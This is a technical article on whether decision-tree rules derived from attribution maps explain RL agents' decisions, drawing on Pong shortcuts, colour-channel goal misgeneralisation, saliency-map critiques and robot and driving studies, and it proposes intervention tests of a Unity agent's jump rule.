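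Maps computed for the agent's chosen action could leak that action to the tree. To rule this out, the program would compute every map for a fixed action, such as "jump" for the jump tree. The turning tree could use one map for "left" and one for "right" in every frame. Repeating the analysis with chosen-action maps would show how much accuracy the leakage adds. A further control would give a tree only the total brightness of each region, without object labels. If this tree predicted the action much better from chosen-action maps than from fixed-action maps, the chosen-action maps would be revealing the choice.

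In the last part of the test, the trees would control the agent from 100 new starting positions, while the network ran alongside and its choices were recorded. The weighted trees need maps from the network, so the options must again be fixed to keep the network's decision from reaching the trees through the maps. The trees would be compared with the trained networks, which succeed every time. If the trees also succeeded in all 100 trials, their true failure rate would probably be below 3%. If they failed, the recorded disagreements would show where the rules first departed from the network, and a few rounds of DAgger would show whether the cause was missing data or features that were too coarse.

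## Whether the rules give the agent's reasons

The rule "if the box fills the South region, jump" can be read as a prediction or as an explanation. As a prediction, it means that the agent usually jumps in frames with plenty of Platform in the South. As an explanation, it means that the agent jumps because of the box there and would otherwise have stayed on the ground. Fidelity tests only the prediction. Hachaj and Piekarczyk also make the causal claim, since they write that the method can estimate "the causes of specific decisions". But they report no experiment in which they changed one thing in the scene to see whether the agent's action changed.

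### When two objects move together

An invented recording from Pong shows why the difference matters. The heights are in pixels, measured from the agent's own paddle.

| Frame | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 above | 18 above | up |
| 2 | 9 above | 10 above | up |
| 3 | 12 below | 11 below | down |
| 4 | 25 below | 22 below | down |

The test "the ball is above the agent's paddle" separates the two actions perfectly, and so does "the opponent's paddle is above the agent's paddle". Both reduce the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0, so CART scores them equally. Only a frame in which the tests give different results would break the tie, for example one with the ball 20 pixels above the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle 20 pixels below it.

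In the Unity scene, one feature can exactly determine another, because the shares of the four classes in a region add up to 1 unless all the weights are zero. If only the box and the floor have any weight in the South region, South_Ground equals 1 minus South_Platform, so "South_Platform above 0.6" selects the same frames as "South_Ground below 0.4". A tree could then describe the jump as a response to either the box or the disappearing floor with equal accuracy.

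### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

Delfosse and colleagues trained a SCoBots agent on Pong whose tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles rather than on the ball. They found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every ten frames, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

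To test this, they used two modified versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, it stops moving after it returns the ball. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), the program freezes the opponent by repeatedly overwriting its vertical position with the previous value while the ball travels towards the agent. This breaks the correlation just when the agent has to position its paddle.

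When the opponent was hidden, both SCoBots and image-based agents dropped to the level of random play, which averages −20.7 points in the normal game. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that scores also drop when the opponent stops moving. Stopping the opponent is a cleaner test than hiding it, because a screen without an opponent could confuse a network simply by being unfamiliar.

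Attribution maps had not revealed this problem. For the image-based agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests an agent that tracks the ball and aims it past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the maps' faithfulness is in doubt. The maps were right that the agents needed the opponent's paddle, but it was a mistake to assume that they needed it for aiming.

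To fix this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. The ball therefore provides enough information to play well, and the earlier agents failed because of what they had learned.

In this case a tree revealed a shortcut that the maps had not made clear. But a SCoBots tree is itself the policy, so its tests determine its actions. The tests in a surrogate fitted to an image-based agent may not be the ones that determine the agent's actions. Because the ball and the paddle have a correlation of 99.6%, the surrogate could split on the ball while the network used the paddle. Naming the objects doesn't solve this, because reasoning about objects does not break the correlation between them, as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* points out.

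Such tests now take little preparation. *JAXtari* (2026), a collection of Atari games designed for easy modification, includes a Pong opponent that stops after its shot, another that moves randomly, and an option to change the colour of the player's paddle.

### A preference that came from a colour channel

The shortcut in Pong involved an object, so a rule could express it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examines a case in which the cue was not an object. It starts from an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), in which an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent reliably went to the gem, as if it were following colour rather than shape.

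Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze with pure colours and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. They tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes. Most again chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

A computer stores colour in red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow has full red and green values and no blue, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. The table shows which channels each object appears in against a black background.

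| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the goal in training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent can see both objects and may choose the line. The same holds, with the colors swapped, for an agent that relies on the red channel.

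Chance partly determines which channel an agent relies on. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 newly trained agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel explains much of that preference but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

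A rule written in object classes can't express any of this. A tree fitted to mazes with red lines, using the classes Line and Gem, would produce the rule "go to the gem, not the line". This rule could match the agent almost perfectly on those mazes and still fail on mazes with green lines. Splitting the classes by colour would improve the predictions, but the rules would then list the agent's choice for each pair of objects without identifying the channel that determines it.

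The Unity agents could have learned a similar shortcut. The gold cylinder is probably the only thing in the scene with a high value in the red channel, since the floor is green and the sky and box are blue. A network that responded only to red would produce the same rules about Collectible as one that recognised a cylinder.

The original maze experiment was also flawed because shrinking the image from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels made the line invisible to the agent about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. This may explain some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem. A simulator's labels could still include a line the agent couldn't see, and a decision tree would then treat the line as an object the agent had ignored.

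### How many claims had been tested

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use attribution maps to explain agents. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims based on such maps, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence, and for one of the three that evidence was more maps from other runs.

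Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using two Atari games whose state they could change directly. The game draws a new image after each change, so the result is a normal frame without blurred or painted-over pixels. They trained the agents with A2C and computed gradient-based, blur-based and object-removal maps.

In Breakout, the attribution map often shows a bright patch where the ball has broken a tunnel through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent aims for the tunnel. If so, the patch should move with the tunnel. The patch became fainter when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. They didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so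 the experiment undermines the map as evidence for aiming but doesn't show that the agent never aims.

The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every few steps.
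- They replaced it with a random number every few steps.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They made it count down from 3,000.

These changes reduced the agent's reward by varying amounts, usually because it died earlier. The score's brightness on the attribution maps hardly changed. The correlation between the changes in reward and brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was significant for only one of the four changes. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but they didn't show which changes would reduce its reward most.

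The last explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to get brighter on the attribution maps as they approached. The measurements gave this little support. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed a weak correlation of −0.28 between distance and brightness. When Atrey and colleagues changed that enemy's distance, the correlation was −0.03, and none of the five enemies showed a significant effect.

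In these case studies, three plausible explanations failed or needed serious qualification. The studies cover two games and do not include Grad-CAM, so they can't show how often such explanations are wrong. The randomised-weights test would not have detected these problems, because it checks whether a map depends on the network, not whether a person has interpreted the map correctly.

### Agents that act alike but differ inside

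An intervention can distinguish two explanations only if the agent would behave differently under each. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) examines agents that behave identically. The Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001, is that many models can fit the same data equally well but differ in which inputs appear to matter.

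Gross and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with a different random seed, to drive a simulated taxi that has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. Each network's input is a list of ten whole numbers, such as the taxi's position and remaining fuel, not an image. The networks learned to copy the best policy for completing five jobs, which a program had calculated.

A verification tool checked every state the taxi could reach under each network, because passengers appear at random places and a few test drives could not prove that two networks behave identically. The tool started from the initial state, looked up the network's action, added every state that could follow, and repeated this until there were no new states. Eighty-two of the 100 networks produced the same set of states and transitions, and all 82 were certain to complete the five jobs.

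Gross and colleagues then used gradients to rank the ten inputs by importance for each network. In some networks the fuel level came second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while in others the order was reversed. The article lists nine groups of networks with identical rankings, covering 21 networks in total. If the list is complete, the remaining 61 networks each had a unique ranking.

Many of these differences are small. Strangely, the input ranked first for all 21 listed networks is a flag that marks the end of the task. The flag should have the same value whenever the taxi still has to act, so it can't explain why the taxi drives north in one state and east in another. A gradient measures how the output would respond if the flag changed, even if the flag never changes during a drive.

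The networks' hidden differences mattered once the task changed. Gross and colleagues gave five of the networks with identical behaviour more than five jobs to complete. The table shows the probability of success.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
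| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

Attribution may therefore carry information that behaviour lacks. No recording of five-job drives could distinguish network 2 from network 3, but their weights already differed in ways that mattered later. But the study doesn't show that the rankings could have predicted which networks would fail, and Gross and colleagues leave the link between attribution and specific task changes to future research.

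Rules based on attribution may therefore differ between agents that act alike. Suppose two Unity agents took the same actions in the same 1,000 frames. The unweighted variant would fit both trees to identical data, so the trees could differ only because of how CART breaks ties. The weighted trees could also differ because the networks' attribution maps differ. This sensitivity to the maps would be an advantage if they reflected how each agent would react to a new scene. If they reflected something like the taxi's flag, the rules would differ for reasons that never affect what the agents do.

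### Why explicit rules still help

Researchers can check a rule that names objects, regions and thresholds because it makes predictions about scenes nobody has recorded. A bright patch on an attribution map is much vaguer. In Pong, the tree's test on the distance between the paddles immediately suggested which object to hide or freeze.

Interventions have also supported attribution findings. In Breakout experiments by Beylier and colleagues, the agents with the most attribution on the bricks were the ones that failed when the bricks changed colour. Beylier and colleagues still stress that attribution alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they combine it with tests of behaviour.

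Atrey and colleagues recommend using attribution maps to generate hypotheses in a standard form: certain objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. The Unity rules can be put in this form. The jump rule would become the hypothesis that the box is bright in the South region because the network has learned to recognise a nearby box, and that this recognition makes the agent jump.

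### Testing the jump rule

Moving the box closer to the agent would prove little, because the box would fill more of the South region, the floor would disappear from that region, and the cylinder would look larger, all at the same time. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention because it changes other relevant things along with the one under study.

A better experiment would change them one at a time. Researchers could save 100 positions in which a Unity agent is about to jump and 100 in which the box is straight ahead but far away, each from a separate episode. They would then redraw these views in Unity, some with a flat mat covering the floor in front of the agent and others with the box in a new colour. The table compares the jump rule with two rival explanations.

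| Scene | Jump rule (nearby box) | Rival: floor missing from the South | Rival: blue in the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box far away, unchanged | stay | stay | stay |
| Box close, unchanged | jump | jump | jump |
| Box far away, grey mat | stay | jump | stay |
| Box far away, blue mat | stay | jump | jump |
| Box close, painted red | jump | jump | stay |

The original recordings contain only unchanged scenes, which can't distinguish between the explanations. Each of the other three scenes distinguishes the jump rule from at least one rival explanation.

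The network outputs a probability of jumping, so a single run per frame is enough. Researchers should decide in advance what would count as a refutation. Suppose the average probability is 0.90 with the box close and 0.02 with the box far away, which gives a midpoint of 0.46. The jump rule would be refuted as an explanation if either mat raised the average above 0.46, or if painting the box red lowered it below that value. The tree's fidelity on the original frames would not change, so the rule could still be a good summary of the agent's behaviour in the normal scene.

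A red box might also stop the agent from jumping simply because the network has never processed that colour. As a control, researchers could leave the nearby box blue and put a red mat of similar size at the edge of the view. If the agent still jumped, the unfamiliar colour alone would not explain the effect. Researchers could also change the size of the cylinder without moving the box. If this changed the jumps, the agent would be judging distance using the cylinder, which isn't part of the jump rule.

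A narrower box would test whether the agent uses the threshold. The rule depends on how much of the South region the box fills, so an agent following it would get closer to a narrow box before jumping, or not jump at all. If the agent jumped from the usual distance, it would probably be using something else, such as the position of the box's lower edge in the image.

If researchers also want the weighted tree's predictions for the altered scenes, they should compute every attribution map for "jump", so that the agent's response can't leak into the tree's inputs.

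The five scenes require 500 frames per agent, or 6,000 for all twelve. Researchers should also retrain each Unity agent several times and repeat the test, because the maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek differed so much between random seeds. If the rule passed for one network but failed for another with the same design and camera, it would describe the result of one training run rather than how agents generally solve this task.

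## What the method assumes about the scene

The jump rule is easy to test because the Unity scene contains only one box, one cylinder, a flat floor and an empty sky. Hachaj and Piekarczyk recommend their method for games and simulations with a clear goal and few object classes. The method also depends on several conditions that they do not list, and a modest change to the scene can violate one of them. The sprite-based trees had a similar problem with the graphics of Boxing and Demon Attack.

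### A short and complete list of classes

Every pixel must belong to a class on the list before the program can add up any attribution. In the Unity scene, four classes cover everything the camera can show. Suppose a red ball rolls across the floor, and the simulator counts its pixels as Ground because it has no class for the ball. If the agent learns to swerve around the ball, the tree can only represent this as a response to the floor.

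Real recordings have such gaps too. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) derives a description of a car's behaviour from nuScenes, a set of recordings from city streets. The nuScenes maps contain the positions of traffic lights but not their colours, so Montese and colleagues treated every light as red. Driving through a green light and running a red one therefore look the same in their data.

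A longer class list causes a different problem because it gives the tree more features to choose from. Nine regions and S classes produce 9·S features, so four classes give 36, ten give 90, and the 23 object categories of nuScenes would give 207 for a single camera.

More features give CART more opportunities to split on a coincidence. Suppose a node has eight frames, four with a jump and four without. If a feature is unrelated to jumping, ordering the frames by its value gives one of 70 equally likely patterns of jumps and non-jumps. In two of these patterns, a single threshold separates the actions perfectly, so the probability is about 3%. With 36 unrelated features, the probability that at least one separates the frames is 65%, and with 207 it is 99.8%. Region-class features are not independent of one another, so the real probabilities are lower, but they still rise with the number of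 classes. Hachaj and Piekarczyk mention requiring a minimum number of frames for a split as a way to keep trees small. This would also prevent many of these coincidental splits.

Hachaj and Piekarczyk think that, of the image's properties, the number of visible classes affects the tree's complexity most. One reason is that each test concerns a single class. Suppose the scene has five kinds of platform, such as crates and benches, each with its own class. The rule "jump if any of them fills the South region" then takes up to five tests in a row, which is more than the printed trees for moving and turning allow. Giving all five the same class would reduce this to one test, but only if the agent treats them alike.

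### One fact under two names

The four shares within a region add up to 1, except in dark regions, where they are all 0, so the fourth share always follows from the other three. Only 27 of the Unity agent's 36 features can therefore vary independently, and a test for a low Ground share is also a test for a high combined share of Platform, Sky and Collectible.

The effect is clearest with two classes. The table shows five invented frames in which the SouthEast region contains only floor and sky. In the fifth frame, the attribution map is dark in that region.

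| Frame | SouthEast_Ground | SouthEast_Sky | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | stay |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | stay |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | jump |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | jump |
| 5 (not used for fitting) | 0 | 0 | unknown |

CART trained on the first four frames can split at SouthEast_Ground ≤ 0.55 or at SouthEast_Sky ≤ 0.45. Both tests reduce the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0, and scikit-learn chooses between equally good splits at random. One reader might therefore get the rule "jump if there is little Ground" and another "jump if there is much Sky" from the same agent and recording.

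The two rules give different predictions only for the fifth frame. Its Ground share is below 0.55, so the first rule predicts a jump, but its Sky share is below 0.45, so the second predicts that the agent stays on the ground. The first four frames give no reason to prefer either prediction.

This may explain why a path to "stay on the ground" in the published jump tree tests the SouthEast for both Ground and Sky. If that region contains only floor and sky, "no Sky" already means that all the attribution there falls on the floor, and the test for Ground matters only when the region is dark in the attribution map. Sky in the lower right corner may then just mean that floor is missing. The program could reveal such cases by printing, next to each chosen test, all the others that would have separated the actions equally well, since CART already calculates their scores.

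### Correct labels

The simulator's labels match the Unity objects exactly, but they could still mislead if the floor were shiny. The agent's image would then show a blue and gold reflection in front of the box, while the simulator would label those pixels Ground because they belong to the floor. If the network responded to the reflection, the tree would list the floor as the reason.

Images from real cameras don't come with labels from a simulator, so a trained model has to supply them. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small error in such a model can change a decision tree's choice. In the paper, a robot performs kitchen tasks such as heating bread, and a tree selects its next skill using concepts extracted from a camera image, such as "bread inside microwave", each with a value between 0 and 1. In one frame, the bread was in the microwave, but the concept's value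 was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave instead of closing it. When Wen and colleagues set the value to 1, the tree chose correctly.

The robot's tree is its policy, so a wrong label leads to a wrong action that someone can notice. The Unity tree is a surrogate and does not control the agent, so a wrong label can make the explanation wrong without changing what the agent does.

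Poor labels also make trees harder to read. Wen and colleagues normally trained their concepts on yes-or-no answers from a vision-language model. When they instead used similarity scores from CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, performance dropped in all four tasks, and the trees became larger.

In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) compared imperfect and exact scene descriptions in driving. A driving model may describe a hazard correctly but choose its path for other reasons, so their program checks a planner's proposed paths against a list of facts about the scene and rejects or shortens any path that contradicts them. As a control, they altered paths in the same frames without consulting the facts.

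On a driving benchmark, the check scored 2.0 points more than the control when it used facts from a vision-language model, a difference that could be due to chance. When it used exact facts from maps and annotations, it scored 3.6 points more than a different control, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. Because the controls differed, comparing these gains doesn't precisely measure the harm from wrong labels, but it suggests that a method can work with perfect labels and show no clear benefit with realistic ones.

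### Objects of one class are interchangeable

Merging objects of the same class is harmless when there is only one box, but if there were a second box without a cylinder, the agent would have no reason to jump onto it.

Suppose the South region has 400 pixels. In one frame, the box with the cylinder covers 240 of them. In another, that box is further away and covers 60, while the empty box covers 180. In the unweighted variant, South_Platform is 0.60 in both frames, although the agent should jump only in the first. No test on Platform can separate the two frames, though the tree might still separate them using the cylinder's position.

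Giving the empty box its own class would solve this but add nine features. It would also work only if the boxes keep their roles. If the cylinder moves from one box to the other during an episode, the class would have to be "the box that currently holds the cylinder", which describes a relation between objects rather than a kind of object.

Montese and colleagues' predicates merge objects in a similar way. "PedestrianNearby" is either yes or no, so one person at the right edge of the road counts the same as ten people directly in front of the car.

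### Nine positions are precise enough

For the "Simple" agent with a 64×64 camera, each region measures about 21×21 pixels. An object four pixels wide can move about 17 pixels sideways within a region without changing its unweighted share. The Unity agent doesn't need greater precision because the box is wide and only has to be roughly in the middle of the view before the agent walks towards it.

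If the agent had to cross a narrow plank, whether it should turn left or right would depend on a few pixels. A plank near the left edge of the South region and one near the right edge could have the same South_Platform value but require opposite turns. The attribution map may give the two sides different weights, but the program adds them up, so the total doesn't show which side the plank is on.

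Atari games often require this kind of precision. The SCoBots rule for Skiing depends on whether a flag is more than 15 pixels away from the skier, but dividing the 160-pixel-wide screen into three columns would make each about 53 pixels wide. The grid could be finer, but with one region per cell of the attribution map, the 64×64 agent would have 36 regions and 144 features, and the compass names would no longer be enough to identify the regions.

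### Apparent size stands in for distance

Hachaj and Piekarczyk read the jump rule as "close enough to the box", but the tree has no distances among its inputs. It has shares of the image, and the size of an object in the image is

f · (actual size / distance),

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The Unity box has a fixed size and stands on a flat floor, so it reaches further into the South region the closer the agent gets.

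Boxes of different sizes and a floor with steps would break this connection. Suppose the camera is 1 m above the floor and points straight ahead. A 1 m cube on a half-metre step 2 m away has the same outline in the image as a 2 m cube on the floor 4 m away. Both are 0.5·f wide and extend 0.25·f above and below the horizon.

If the step is the same colour as the floor, the two images are almost identical, and the agent may jump in both cases. The tree would then predict both jumps correctly and its fidelity would not drop, but "the agent jumps when it is close enough" would be false for the larger cube. An agent with a second camera or a depth sensor could tell the cubes apart and jump only at the near one. The tree would then be wrong about one of the cubes, because its features would be the same for both.

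### One frame is enough

Each row in the tree's training data describes a single frame. This suits the Unity agents, whose networks have no memory and compute action probabilities from one image at a time. Only the cylinder moves on its own.

Many agents receive several recent frames so they can judge speed. If the Unity box slid towards and away from the agent, such an agent could time its jump by the box's direction. Two frames might then have the same 36 features but different actions, and no decision tree using only those features could predict both.

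The simplest remedy is to add the previous frame's features, which doubles the number of features to 72. Wen and colleagues tested this on their robot by giving the tree the concept values from both the previous and current steps. The table shows the completion rate, which is the share of an episode's decisions that the tree gets right before its first mistake.

| Task | Current step only | With previous step |
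|---|---|---|
| Storing fruits and snacks | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| Heating bread | 35.7% | 84.6% |
| Preparing a cola | 78.4% | 95.1% |
| Brewing coffee | 22.6% | 37.1% |

The largest gain is in heating bread, where the robot uses the same skills more than once and must account for its earlier actions. Storing fruits and snacks follows a fixed sequence in which the current image mostly determines the next step, so the previous one adds nothing. The coffee result is less certain because the completion rates had standard deviations of 14 to 17 percentage points across five runs.

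Adding one frame is not enough for an agent with a longer memory. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built Atari agents whose memory of earlier steps determines where they attend in the next image. Such an agent can act differently on two identical frames if earlier events, possibly much earlier, were different. A tree would also need the memory's contents as inputs, and these are unnamed numbers, like the features in SILVER.

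### What matters is in view

Mott and colleagues also point out that saliency maps can't show when an agent acts because something is absent from the frame. An attribution map assigns scores only to parts of the image, so it can't score an absent object.

The Unity task only partly meets this condition. When the agent turns to search for the box, it probably does so because the box is out of view. In such a frame, the map for "turn left" can only highlight floor and sky, so the agent might appear to be turning because of them.

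A decision tree can express absence to some extent, for example with the test "Center_Platform ≤ 0.01". But in the weighted method, a share of 0 can mean either that the region contains no part of the box or that the map gives the box's pixels there no weight. In the unweighted variant, 0 always means that the box is not in the region. A path may also need up to nine tests, one for each region, to show that the box is nowhere in view, and a tree of depth 4 allows only four. Four tests may be enough in the Unity scene, where a distant box appears near the horizon, but not in a scene where objects can also hang from the ceiling.

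Hidden objects are harder still. Suppose a guard who catches jumping agents sometimes walks behind the box. An agent with a memory might wait until the guard comes out on the other side. But while the guard is out of sight, no pixel is labeled Guard, so the features are the same as if the guard had left.

Mott and colleagues' agents also used empty places. In Space Invaders, they attended to spots on either side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crossed one, the ship moved the other way. Mott and colleagues call these spots "trip wires". Until a bullet arrives, a trip wire contains only background, so a program that looked up the label at that spot would give the background as the reason for the agent's behaviour, although the agent was in effect checking for bullets.

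### When the game changes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports the largest test of how agents cope with changed scenes. Researchers trained agents on 17 Atari games and then tested them on 32 modified versions, most of them meant to be easier or no harder. About 130 people also played 15 of the games and one modification of each, and their average scores rose in 13 of these modifications.

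The table gives results for two kinds of image-based agent. One was trained with PPO, like the Unity agents, and the other with IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 | −1 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
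| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 | 8 | 33 | 35 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 13,525 | 0 | 6,244 | 0 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 18 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 11,514 | 8,252 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the image-based methods overall, but it still lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The Kangaroo result is harder to interpret because removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. The agents could still have earned points by collecting fruit and climbing to the young kangaroo, but they scored nothing.

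Agents that receive objects instead of colours barely reacted to the colour changes. The tree-based SCoBots had the smallest performance loss of any agents tested, at 20% overall, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But when the rules or object movements changed, all the object-based agents lost a lot of performance in most games. Receiving objects as input therefore protects an agent against new colours but does not stop it from learning shortcuts that involve those objects.

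A surrogate tree can miss the effect of a colour change on an image-based agent. In the unweighted variant, recolouring an object changes none of the features, so the tree's predictions stay the same. If one fitted such a tree to the PPO agent in Boxing, it would still predict a strong player's moves after the colour change, while the agent itself lost. The weighted features could change with the attribution map, but the new predictions might still be wrong. Rules from the Unity method are therefore reliable only for scenes that look like the recording, and having the same objects in the same positions is not enough.

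### Driving and robot footage

Recent work on cars and robots uses parts of the procedure separately. In *TuringPAI*, XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026) computed attribution maps for a model that drives a car. The model receives four consecutive frames from seven cameras and plans the car's path for the next six seconds as 72 points. The team used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of inputs from a baseline to the actual input.

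In a daytime left turn, the maps highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near the crossing. In one at night, they highlighted a traffic signal and the rear of the vehicle in front. The team compared the maps from two versions of the model by eye and found that both versions relied on broadly similar objects. It did not add up the attribution for each class or extract any rules, so the maps do not show whether the cyclist made the car slow down, change its path or neither.

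The Unity features would become unwieldy here. Seven cameras with nine regions each and the 23 categories of nuScenes would give 1,449 features per moment, or 5,796 for four frames. The tree would also have to predict a path instead of choosing between three options. One could first convert the path into manoeuvres, as Montese and colleagues used thresholds to convert speeds and steering angles into labels such as "Brake" and "TurnLeft".

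Montese and colleagues described each moment with eleven predicates, including the car's speed and steering angle, its position in the lane, and the presence of a crosswalk or a pedestrian. They did not use attribution maps. Their program connects these descriptions in a graph that gives the probability of each action and of the situation that follows. It then calculates how likely the car is to fulfil an assumed intention, such as braking for pedestrians at a crosswalk.

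Even this coarse description allows 122,880 combinations of values, while the 830 recordings contain about 33,000 frames. Many combinations are impossible or rare, but Montese and colleagues still had to limit the detail of their predicates. Their method needs no access to the car's software, so it can be used widely, but it describes only what the car tends to do in each situation. It cannot determine whether the car brakes because of the pedestrian or the crosswalk.

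*ConceptTree* comes closest to producing rules from real camera images. A language model proposes concepts for each task, people review them, and the finished tree makes each decision in at most seven tests. The tree did better than a linear model with the same concepts on the harder tasks, and it reached 37.1% on brewing coffee, compared with 5.5% for a vision-language model that chose skills directly. But Wen and colleagues built a new, readable policy, so their results do not show that a tree could explain an existing network. They also name the fixed list of concepts as a limitation in more open-ended tasks.

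Hachaj and Piekarczyk say it is an open question how well their method would perform in complex real environments. They are optimistic because simulators now produce almost photorealistic images and developers often train a system in simulation before using it in the real world. They also note that for some applications, such as computer games, the simulation is the only environment that matters.

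More realistic graphics would not supply labels for a real camera or remove the other conditions. A robot in an ordinary room would encounter several chairs of the same class, moving people and objects hidden behind furniture. A useful first experiment would rebuild the Unity task with a real box on a real floor and compare the tree's fidelity under hand-corrected labels with its fidelity under labels from a segmentation model. If the tree matched the agent only with the corrected labels, labelling would be the main obstacle. If it failed with both, the features or the network's response to real images would be the more likely cause.
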